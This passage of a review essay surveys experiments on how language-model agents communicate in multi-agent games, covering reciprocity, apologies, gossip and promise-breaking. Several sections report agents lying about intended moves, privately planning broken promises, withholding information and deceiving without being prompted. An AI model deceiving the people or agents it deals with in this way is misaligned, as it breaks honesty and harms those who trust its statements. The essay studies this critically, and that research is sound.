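*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) is the closest test of what agents know about a channel. Each group of Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models played five rounds of Madmoun and Lahlou's four-agent Stag Hunt, in which the stag hunters get nothing if even one agent hunts hare. Every agent broadcast one word a round, but the program could limit who saw it. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In a star, a central agent saw every word and the other three saw only the central agent's.

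In half the conditions the prompt stated who could see what, and in the other half the program applied the same limits without telling the agents. The table shows the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted the stag, across 20 games per condition.

| Who sees the messages | Disclosed | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 100% |
| Neighbours in a ring | 5% | 100% |
| Central agent in a star | 0% | 80% |

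El Mir and colleagues conclude that the agents failed to cooperate because they reasoned about hidden information, not because they lacked it. Agents in the silent ring missed just as many words and still cooperated every time. Results were similar when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced some of the models, with 96 to 100 per cent cooperation in the silent ring.

However, the two kinds of prompt differed in more than disclosure. The disclosed version included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The silent version left out the number of players, so an agent could not tell that anyone was missing. It also left unseen players' past actions out of the record, which could have kept a failure in one round from spreading to the next.

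These differences affect the results even when nothing is hidden. In the ordinary game, where everyone saw every word and the prompt said nothing about visibility, all four agents hunted the stag in 77 per cent of rounds. The silent version without hidden messages reached 100 per cent, though it apparently differed only in omitting the number of players. The disclosed version without hidden messages reached 70 per cent, so the question about safety did little harm by itself.

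A fairer comparison keeps the type of prompt the same. In a ring, hiding messages lowered full cooperation from 70 to 5 per cent when the prompt disclosed that they were hidden, and had no effect when it did not. In a star, full cooperation fell by 70 points with disclosure and 20 points without it. Disclosure seems to matter a great deal, though less than the raw gap of 95 points in the ring suggests. Some of the remaining difference may come from the question about safety, which is more alarming when there really are unseen players.

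It is less certain that reasoning causes the failure, and El Mir and colleagues offer this mechanism as a conjecture. The agents' doubts would also be sensible, because hunting the stag requires about 67 per cent confidence in each of the others, and an agent gains no confidence from a message it knows it has missed. The models also differed in the disclosed ring, where Llama and Qwen still hunted the stag in 67 and 59 per cent of their choices, while Mixtral and DeepSeek did so in less than 10 per cent. An experimenter could isolate the cause by changing only the sentence that says some messages are hidden, and keeping the number of players, the record and the question about safety the same.

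### How far each explanation is supported

The explanation with the broadest support is that messages convey information. Agents respond differently to friendly and selfish messages, and their choices follow numbers written by another agent but not random ones. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) found that messages from agents not instructed to deceive carried about 0.5 bits of information about the sender's next action, compared with 0.02 bits for agents told to deceive. One bit would be enough to predict which of two equally likely actions the sender will take. Nobody has yet shown how much of the rise in cooperation this information explains, because the replays measured steadiness.

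Extra text affects agents' behaviour by itself, but not in a consistent direction. It steadied three of the four small models when it was not labelled as the partner's, and it made Mistral's agents less cooperative. Extra text is therefore a poor general explanation for reduced conflict, but a study without an irrelevant-text control cannot rule it out.

The evidence that announcing an action binds an agent to it is weak and varies by model. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents formed a private plan, announced an action and then acted. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had already planned more than 90 per cent of the breaches privately, so announcing something else had not changed what they did. But some models did treat announcements as binding. In Shi and colleagues' earlier study of public promises, one agent in a fishing game gave "sticking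 to my commitment" as part of its reasoning. The evidence still lacks an experiment in which agents write messages that nobody receives.

The agents' knowledge that they had a channel is the most natural explanation for the peaceful first moves in Chupilkin's game, but the support for it is indirect. El Mir and colleagues show that describing a channel's limits can destroy cooperation, but they do not show that having a channel creates it. Most comparisons cannot isolate the effect of this knowledge because it changes along with the messages. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told agents in their silent games that they could not communicate, which might itself discourage cooperation. Knowing about a channel is also not always reassuring, since in Seyedin and colleagues' public goods game, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less with private messages than with none.

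## How messages repair reciprocity after a mistake

Reciprocity can break down and recover only if play continues after a defection, and play never continues after one in Chupilkin's game. Mistakes are a good test of whether messages help reciprocity recover, because they can start a conflict that neither agent wanted.

An agent shows direct reciprocity when it helps a partner because that partner helped it, and indirect reciprocity when it does so because the partner helped others. Forgiveness means cooperating when strict reciprocity calls for defection. All three describe what an agent does, whereas trust is its estimate of what its partner will do. An agent that copies its partner's last move reciprocates without needing to trust it. One that always cooperates may trust its partner completely, but it does not reciprocate. An agent can also forgive without trust, for example by ignoring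 every third defection. Messages could therefore restore cooperation by raising trust or by changing the rule an agent follows.

### How one mistake echoes

Tit-for-tat, the best-known reciprocal strategy, copies the partner's previous move. It won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the 1980s, according to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and A defects by accident in round two.

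| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

In round three, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. They swap moves in round four and in every round after that. Both follow their rule exactly, but each now earns 5 points every two rounds instead of 6.

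A second mistake can end the alternation or make things worse. If B cooperates by accident when it was due to defect, both go back to cooperating. If A defects by accident when it was due to cooperate, both keep copying each other's defections until another mistake happens. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four combinations of moves, which gives each agent (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players choosing at random would do just as well. Rarer mistakes only delay this result. If each action has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, the expected payoff falls to 2.35 by round ten.

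If A writes after round two that its defection was a mistake, and B believes it, B can cooperate in round three, which would stop the echo before it starts. A can also end the echo without a message, by accepting B's retaliation in round three and cooperating in round four. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that some models, including Llama 3.3 70B, use cooperative moves as signals to repair trust after early defections.

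Another remedy is to forgive some defections without asking why they happened. If an agent forgives one defection in three, the echo ends after two retaliations on average. But a partner that always defects then earns 2.33 points a round instead of 1, and the forgiving agent earns 0.67 instead of 1. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the same trade-off, in which a good strategy has to recover quickly from mistakes without being exploited too much. Believable explanations would ease the trade-off, because an agent could forgive accidents and punish other defections.

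A deliberate defector can also claim to have made a mistake, but the claim becomes less believable the more often the agent repeats it. If 10 per cent of actions go wrong, an agent that always means to cooperate has less than a 1 per cent chance of defecting eight or more times in 30 rounds. A partner that counts defections can therefore catch an agent that lies often, but it cannot tell whether any particular claim is a lie.

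### Messages in a game with accidents

Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents run by Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google. The agents played a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs, and the program had a 10 per cent chance of reversing each chosen action, which meant about six reversals a game. The prompt included a warning that players could take unintended actions but not the error rate, and agents never learned which of their partner's defections were accidents. In games with messages, each agent wrote one sentence after choosing its action, and its partner read the sentence before making the next choice.

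Each agent had one of three hidden personas. Neutral agents had no instructions beyond the game. Benevolent agents were instructed to value the opponent's payoff as much as their own and avoid deception, but to defend their score if the opponent tried to exploit them. Deceptive agents were instructed to put their own payoff first and could consider misleading the opponent. Every pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

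Messages made neutral agents more forgiving. The probability that a neutral agent returned to cooperation after both agents had defected rose from 0.09 to 0.22. If that probability were the same in every round, the average wait before cooperating again would fall from 11 rounds to between four and five. Messages can also help both agents resume cooperation in the same round, which matters because an agent that cooperates alone earns nothing in that round.

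In one game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting but hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18. In a silent game, one agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The agents then retaliated at different times, much as in the tit-for-tat example. By round 20 both were defecting, and they continued until the end. The defection in round 6 was deliberate, so messages may help agents recover from deliberate defections as well as accidental ones.

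Tirapongprasert and colleagues also compared the agents' choices with a library of known strategies. Without messages, neutral agents most resembled harsh versions of tit-for-tat, such as one that answers each defection with two. With messages, they resembled more forgiving versions, so they seemed to follow a different rule, whether or not they also trusted each other more.

Forgiving makes sense only if messages are a good guide to what the sender will do. The study measures this with mutual information, which is the amount by which a message reduces uncertainty about the sender's next action, given what happened in the current round. If cooperation and defection are equally likely, a message that allows a correct guess 89 per cent of the time reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to

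−0.89 log₂ 0.89 − 0.11 log₂ 0.11 = 0.5 bits,

so it has provided the other 0.5, about as much as messages from neutral and benevolent agents did. The 0.02 bits in deceptive agents' messages correspond to guessing correctly 58 per cent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin.

A low figure does not prove that an agent lies, since an agent that always defected and always admitted it would score zero because its messages would leave nothing more to learn. The rate of broken promises is clearer evidence. Deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, neutral agents 1.1 per cent and benevolent agents none. The deceptive agents' prompt invited them to mislead, so these figures do not show how often the model would lie without that persona.

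The benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 28 per cent of rounds without messages and 33 per cent with them. They were instructed to resist exploitation, which may explain the low rates, since an accidental defection looks just like an attempt to exploit.

*I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people could state their intended action in a repeated game with errors. Most messages were honest. Communication raised cooperation when cooperating paid well, but lowered it when cooperating paid less. Arechar and colleagues conclude that free messages help only when players already have a selfish reason to cooperate.

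Gemma's agents had a reason to cooperate, because their prompt gave a 70 per cent chance of another round after each one. At those odds and without accidents, an agent can expect 10 points if it and its partner both play grim trigger, but only 7.3 if it always defects against a grim-trigger partner. Gemma might respond differently if the gain from cooperation were smaller. Other models might also respond differently, since Affonso found a 48-fold range in cooperation rates.

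### Which personas survive

Tirapongprasert and colleagues used replicator dynamics to see which personas would last in a larger population. In this model, a type's share of the population grows when the type earns more than the average. The share changes at a rate equal to its current size multiplied by the difference between the type's payoff and the average payoff. The table shows the points per round that each persona earned against each opponent. These figures fit the outcome reported for games with messages.

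| Persona | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Deceptive agents earn the least against every type of opponent, so their share of any mixed population shrinks. A deceiver gains from a trusting partner for a while, but then the partner stops cooperating and both earn low payoffs from then on.

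To allow for chance, the researchers redrew the games at random 2,000 times and repeated the analysis. With messages, deceptive agents disappeared, and a population of only benevolent agents was stable in 70 per cent of the draws. Without messages, a population of only deceptive agents was stable in 26 per cent.

But the surviving agents are not the most cooperative ones. Against neutral opponents, benevolent agents earn only 0.01 points more than neutral agents, a very small difference for only 15 games per pairing. If benevolent agents take over, the average payoff falls from 2.33 in an all-neutral population to 1.90. In this model, messages kept out deceivers but did not lead the population to the best available outcome.

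### When nobody can shut out the deceiver

Messages had the opposite effect on deceivers in a public goods game with four Gemma agents. In each round, every agent either harvests apples, which the harvesters divide equally, or cleans up waste and gets nothing. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners keep it steady. If too much waste builds up, the crop shrinks and eventually fails.

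| Group | Messages | Lone agent's payoff per round | Payoff of each other agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| One deceptive, three benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | No | 4.03 | 1.72 | 9.19 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | Yes | 1.50 | 2.39 | 8.67 |

A lone deceiver earned almost twice as much with messages as without. The group as a whole also earned more, but the benevolent agents' payoffs fell by about a third. Deceptive agents had pledged to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which they harvested. The agents around them cleaned in 71 to 78 per cent of rounds with messages, up from 62 or 63 per cent without.

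When agents could not communicate, a lone neutral agent also did well among benevolent agents, but messages removed that advantage. Messages therefore made the division fairer when the newcomer was honest and less equal when it was dishonest.

The two games differ in how an agent can respond to a cheat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that stops cooperating with a defector raises its own payoff from 0 to 1, lowers the defector's from 5 to 1, and harms nobody else. Cleaning, by contrast, benefits every harvester, so an agent that stops cleaning also hurts the honest ones. If the deceiver and one honest agent harvest a crop of 12 apples while two others clean, each harvester gets 6. If one cleaner protests by harvesting too, all three harvesters get 4, so the original honest harvester loses as much as the deceiver. Waste then rises by 4 units a round, which eventually reduces the crop for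 everyone.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues add that a public channel lets liars escape blame, because no single partner has to take on the burden of challenging them. But the prompt shows every agent who harvested and who cleaned in earlier rounds, so the others could have noticed the broken pledges. They had no way to punish only the deceiver. The two games also differ in other ways, including the number of players, so a direct test would let agents exclude a named member from the harvest and leave the rest of the game unchanged.

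### Apologies from newer models

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied apologies as a way to repair cooperation, using four commercial models in self-play. Both agents learned from the prompt how the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma had ended. Each agent decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and saw the other's decision and message before choosing its next move. The table covers cases in which one agent had defected against a cooperative partner and then apologised.

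| Model | Apologising agent cooperates next | Partner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Gemini agents almost always cooperated after apologising, but more than half of their partners retaliated despite the apology. The same retaliation occurs in round three of the tit-for-tat example.

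Cooperation recovered more easily when both agents had defected. GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents nearly always apologised, and nearly always cooperated in the next round. Perhaps this is easier because neither agent is worse off than the other and neither has a reason to get even. Cooperating after mutual defection is also real forgiveness, since an agent playing tit-for-tat would keep defecting.

The study cannot show that apologies caused any of this, because the agents chose when to apologise. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised so consistently after defecting that there are almost no cases without an apology for comparison. Claude apologised less consistently. After its own one-sided defections, it cooperated in 73 per cent of cases if it had apologised and 41 per cent if it had not, and its partner also cooperated more often after an apology. Mistral showed the reverse pattern after mutual defection,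 cooperating 49 per cent of the time if it had apologised and 94 per cent if it had not. To measure the effect, Ufeoshi and colleagues would need to deliver or withhold apologies at random.

### Gossip between agents that never meet again

An agent that meets each partner only once cannot repay a favour or an injury. Reciprocity must then be indirect, so third parties need to learn what happened. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ALIGN, a system that lets agents spread this information through public gossip.

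The main test was a donation game with nine agents, all run by the same model. In each of 36 rounds, one agent could give up 1 point so that another received 5. No pair met twice, and agents alternated between the donor and recipient roles. When gossip was allowed, the recipient then wrote a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Future donors could read all earlier messages.

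Gossip makes donating worthwhile if donors refuse to help anyone with a record of defection. An agent in good standing gives up 1 point as a donor and receives 5 the next time it plays. If it values a point in its next turn at γ points now, donating is worthwhile when 5γ is at least 1, or γ is at least 0.2. The prompt set γ at 0.99. Without gossip, nobody else learns about a refusal, so a selfish agent should never donate. Even with gossip, it should not donate if it knows which round is the last, by backward induction.

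| Model | Donations without gossip | Donations with gossip | With gossip and a known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

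Most models followed the theory closely, but GPT-4o mini donated every time, even when Zhu and colleagues lowered γ to 0.1, where donating is no longer in the donor's interest. Its donations are therefore poor evidence of reciprocity. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode never donated at that value.

Cooperation dropped sharply when agents could gossip only by sending a 1 or a 0 with no agreed meaning. Agreeing on a meaning helped, but several models still cooperated less than they did with full sentences. Gossip also gave some protection against cheats. As reports accumulated about a member that always defected, agents donated less to it, and most models earned more than a pair of attackers that praised each other and slandered everyone else.

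Some of the effect may come from the prompt. Donors in the gossip version read that the recipient's message would stay on record and could affect how others later treated the donor, which is close to an explanation of indirect reciprocity. Donors in the other version read that nobody else would observe their action.

ALIGN also does not address mistakes, because its donors never defect by accident. Its theory relies on a rule of helping only those who have never defected, so a single accident would permanently ruin an agent's reputation. When gossiping, agents would have to distinguish accidents from selfishness and from justified refusals to help a known defector. Models may disagree on such cases. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) found that models largely agreed when judging how people treat partners in good standing,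 but differed over cooperation with partners who had a bad reputation. Such disagreements can be damaging because some well-known reputation rules become unstable once observers hold different opinions of the same agent (*The Reciprocity Gradient*, 2026).

### People playing with a language model

If messages work mainly by repairing cooperation, talking throughout a game should help more than talking only at the start. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested this with 234 people in Britain. Each person played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and an 80 per cent chance after each round that another would follow. Most participants knowingly played against GPT-5.2, while one group played against other people.

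| Partner | Chat | Person cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% | 69% |

One conversation at the start raised people's cooperation by 35 points, and further conversations added less than one. (The groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 and the group that played it in silence were at different universities, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.)

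The likely reason is that there was little to repair. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about 90 per cent of games or more. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 82 to nearly 100 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of chat.

Repair seems to matter more when mistakes are common. Anwar and Georgalos compare their results with an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people played each other for the same payoffs but each action had a 10 per cent chance of registering as its opposite. In that experiment, cooperation rose from 26 to 79 per cent with a conversation at the start, and to 90 per cent with conversations before every round. The two experiments also differed in the type of partner, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of mistakes.

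Chat also seems to have made retaliation milder. In silent games, GPT-5.2 punished almost every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about six cases out of ten it kept defecting until the game ended. With chat before every round, the average punishment fell to 0.85 rounds, and 68 per cent of defections went unpunished. Players who had threatened to punish a defection did so in only half of the 108 cases in which their partner then defected.

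It is less clear that chat made people more reciprocal. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies best fitted people's choices. Among those who chatted before every round, tit-for-tat fitted 40 per cent of people with a human partner and none with GPT-5.2. Unconditional cooperation fitted 40 per cent of those who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, and 6 per cent of those who played it without chat. These estimates are uncertain, because the two strategies look identical until somebody defects, and only 16 per cent of rounds in the group that chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round followed a defection. If the estimates are right, many people responded to repeated conversation with the model by cooperating whatever it did, rather than by reciprocating.

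## Broken promises, bluffs and threats

The deceptive Gemma agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, but their prompt had invited them to mislead. Models without a deceptive persona also break promises, though the harm varies widely.

An agent breaks a promise when its action differs from the one it announced. If it announces "do nothing" and then attacks, it may have lied about a planned attack, or it may have made the announcement honestly and changed its mind after hearing from the others. The victim suffers the same attack either way.

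An agent that announces an attack and then does nothing has also broken its word. If it never meant to attack, the threat was a bluff. This mismatch does not harm the partner unless the threat leads it to attack pre-emptively. A single figure for promise-breaking combines all these cases.

### Promises that the models did not write

Two studies by overlapping teams used the same six games.

| Game | Rules |
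|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. |
| Public Goods | Each player keeps or gives up to 5 tokens. The pot grows by half, and everyone gets an equal share. |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Each player catches 0 to 5 fish. If the average catch exceeds 3, everyone gets nothing. |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | A volunteer gets 0. The others get 1 if anyone volunteers and lose 5 if nobody does. |
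| El Farol Bar | Players who go to the bar get 10 if fewer than half the group goes, and lose 5 otherwise. Staying at home pays 0. |
| Weakest Link | Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, and gets three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. |

The Diner's Dilemma is the closest of these to a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a group of five, switching to the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and 1.2 to its share of the bill. But each diner gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

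In a study of one-shot games, Shi and colleagues told each of nine models what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its real choice. They covered every combination of announcements in groups of three, four and five players, asked each question five times and took the most common answer. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

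The researchers sorted these departures by who would gain if the other players kept their word. The last column shows how often models made each kind when they could.

| Type of departure | Agent's own payoff | Outcome for the group | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Better | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Better | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No better | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No better | No better | 19.3% |

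In one fishing scenario, breaking a promise helps everyone. Three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model has announced that it will catch two, and the others four each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten and get nothing. By catching one fish instead of two, the model saves the lake and earns 1.

Only selfish departures from an announced choice resemble an attack on a trusting partner. In the Diner's Dilemma, five of the nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, broke every promise to order the cheap dish. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, kept most of its promises to order the cheap dish, and switched to it every time it had announced the expensive one.

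The study's main weakness as a measure of lying is that the models did not write the promises. The prompt also told them to maximise their payout, so a model could reasonably ignore an assigned announcement as irrelevant. It would still appear to break its word often, because its choice would differ from the announcement half the time in a game with two actions and five times in six in a game with six. Three games have two actions and three have six, so its average rate would be 66.7 per cent. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly that, with about 50 per cent in each two-action game and 83 per cent in each six-action game. The overall average was lower, at 56.6 per cent, so the models as a group paid some attention to their announcements.

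Because the researchers chose the announcements, the same design also let them test whether announcing an action makes a model more likely to take it. It clearly did for Qwen3-30B in the Public Goods game, where the model gave exactly the announced number of tokens in every scenario, even though giving nothing always earned more. GPT-5-mini's choices show no such effect.

### Private plans and public announcements

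In their later study of repeated games, Shi and colleagues let agents write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents announced their actions in turn, so later speakers could see what earlier ones had said, and then each agent chose its action in private. The table shows the share of announcements that agents broke when all five were copies of the same model.

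| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The rates run from 0 to 98.6 per cent. No single model covers the whole range, although the paper says that one does. Each model's rate does vary by more than 60 points between games, so a model's honesty in one game is a poor guide to its honesty in another.

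The pattern partly follows the incentives. In Weakest Link, an agent does best to make full effort if it expects the others to, so a promise of full effort is self-committing. All three models broke relatively few promises in that game, and Claude broke none. In the Diner's Dilemma, a promise to order the cheap dish is not self-committing.

These results also show that how models treat assigned promises is an unreliable guide to how they treat promises they write themselves. Shi and colleagues had argued that models willing to break assigned promises would probably break their own. In Weakest Link, GPT-5 broke 83 per cent of its assigned announcements, while the newer GPT-5.2 broke 15 per cent of those it wrote. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5 broke 50 per cent of its assigned announcements and GPT-5.2 broke 97 per cent of its own. An agent that writes its own announcements can choose ones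 it means to keep or lie every time.

Across the 18 combinations of model and game, agents broke about 49 per cent of their announcements, and they had planned about four fifths of these breaches. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama had planned almost all of theirs.

Changes of mind were common where the best action depends on what the others do. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents changed their minds in 27.9 per cent of cases and carried out a planned lie in only 1.3 per cent. An agent that plans to volunteer has a good reason to reconsider once it hears that someone else will. In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish always gives a higher payoff, so the others' announcements give an agent no selfish reason to reconsider. Agents also backed out of planned lies. In 22 per cent of cases in the El Farol game, Claude planned to act against its announcement and then did what it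 had announced.

The prompts may have encouraged agents to plan lies. They asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two might differ. They later asked for the agent's "ACTUAL" action and stressed that this choice was "PRIVATE". They also told agents to maximise their own payout.

### False announcements that accompany cooperation

Five Llama agents playing the Diner's Dilemma broke 98.4 per cent of their announcements, almost always by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They still earned 2.99 points each, almost the 3 available from cooperation. GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly as many announcements, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and they earned 2 points each.

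The Llama agents' ratings of each other make this more surprising. After each round, agents rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 (the other "will definitely defect/lie") to 5 (it reliably keeps its word). The Llama agents cooperated almost perfectly, yet their average rating was 1.07, nearly the lowest possible.

This fits poorly with the idea that messages produce cooperation by building trust. However, the ratings measure honesty, not whether agents expect each other to show restraint. An agent that always lies about its order but always cooperates deserves a 1 for honesty, even if everyone can predict that it will cooperate.

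False announcements did more harm in the El Farol game. The Llama agents announced that they would go to the bar and then nearly always stayed home, earning an average of 0.01 each. Two of them could have gone every night and earned 10 each.

### Honesty about defecting

Some agents became more honest over the ten rounds. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, all the Claude agents went against what they had announced, but only 6 per cent did so in the second. Their payoffs stayed close to 2, which means they kept ordering the expensive dish but stopped lying about it.

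The Public Goods game shows how differently two models can use honesty. The average payoff in this game is 5 plus half the average number of tokens given, so readers can calculate the average contribution from the average payoff.

| | Announcements broken, first round | Announcements broken, last round | Tokens given, first round | Tokens given, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0.0 | 2.1 |
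| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both models learned to announce what they would do. Claude agents also learned to give about two of their five tokens, while GPT-5.2 agents gave almost nothing.

Something similar happened in some groups that mixed Claude with GPT-5.2. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, about 90 per cent of both models' announcements were false promises to order the cheap dish. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive one, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0, but their payoffs stayed at 2. However, four GPT-5.2 agents playing with one Claude agent broke 66 per cent of their announcements over the whole game.

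Honest messages can therefore raise these ratings without making anyone more cooperative. In a game where players choose between attack and restraint, a player who truthfully announced an attack would let the other side protect itself but would not prevent the conflict.

### When different models read the same promise

A cooperative agent may do badly among models that behave differently. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62 each. It did even worse when it announced last and could see every other announcement.

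Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts to it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk.

The reported figures fit this explanation poorly. When the other four diners order the expensive dish, a diner gets −1.8 for ordering the cheap one and 2 for ordering the expensive one. Llama's payoffs therefore imply that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 per cent with Claude. But GPT-5.2 broke 79 per cent of its announcements in these groups, while Claude broke 14 per cent.

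Claude ordered the expensive dish almost every time, so it must usually have told Llama truthfully that it would. Llama was therefore more cooperative towards the model that usually warned it. Misplaced faith in promises can explain only a small part of Llama's losses to Claude. A simpler explanation is that Llama often orders the cheap dish whatever the other player announces, as it does when it plays copies of itself.

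The results also depend on which models play together. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents reportedly earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT-5.2 agents. That would require GPT-5.2 to order the cheap dish about nine times in ten, a rate it never reached when playing copies of itself, so the figure may be a mistake.

Mixed groups are risky for a cooperative model in a game like this one. The gaps were smaller in most of the other games, where one agent's cooperation benefits defectors less.

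### Deception without strategic prompts

Models also mislead when the prompt doesn't mention deception. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, had eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3.1 70B, choose a move in secret and then write to the other player. Because the models had already chosen, a message that didn't match the move was a false report, not a change of mind. The prompt did, however, tell the models to earn as many points for themselves as they could.

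Several of the games used Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so each player can gain by misleading the other. Each row of the table pools 144 trials from each of the eight models.

| Game and conditions | False messages |
|---|---|
| Matching Pennies, message sent before the other player chooses | 19% |
| Same game, with a reminder that lying is wrong | 9% |
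| Same game, message sent after the other player has chosen | 4% |
| Game in which every payoff is zero | 6% |
| Stag Hunt | 15% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, moves labelled A and B | 31% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, moves labelled "cooperate" and "defect" | 50% |

Mismatches occurred at a rate of 4 to 6 per cent when the models could gain nothing by lying, which gives an idea of how many are mere errors. The models lied several times as often when a lie could help them. Reminding them that lying is wrong worked much better on some models than on others. GPT-4 Turbo's false messages fell from 23 to none, while Llama 3 70B's fell only from 71 to 58.

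In the Stag Hunt, models said they would choose the cooperative move but chose the safe one in 164 trials, and did the opposite in only eight. Taylor and Bergen had not expected lying to benefit the models in this game. Most of the false messages fit Aumann's concern that a sender that plays safe will still present itself as cooperative. Even so, about 85 per cent of trials contained no false message.

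These models are old, and the games force every agent to send a message. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) tested GPT-5.4 in a simulated settlement whose members gather resources. A story set out the agents' goals, and they could write freely or stay silent. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy.

| Agents' goals | Deceptive messages | Planned rounds for each impulsive one |
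|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 28.65% | 0.24 |
| Competitive | 21.65% | 4.01 |

Agents with shared goals deceived each other more often than competitive agents did, partly because the competitive agents hoarded resources and stopped talking, which left fewer messages that could be false. About four fifths of the deceptive rounds among agents with shared goals were also impulsive, so some may have involved careless statements rather than attempts to exploit anyone. Fabrication became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement ran out of resources.

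When agents planned to deceive, they mostly withheld information. Between 61 and 93 per cent of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message. This helps explain why planned lies were so common in the repeated games, where every agent had to announce something. An agent can hide its intentions by staying silent if the rules allow it, but otherwise it has to lie or reveal them.

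Silence also makes it harder to compare games with and without a message channel. If hostile agents stop sending messages, the messages that remain will look friendlier than the group is.

### Signals in simulated nuclear crises

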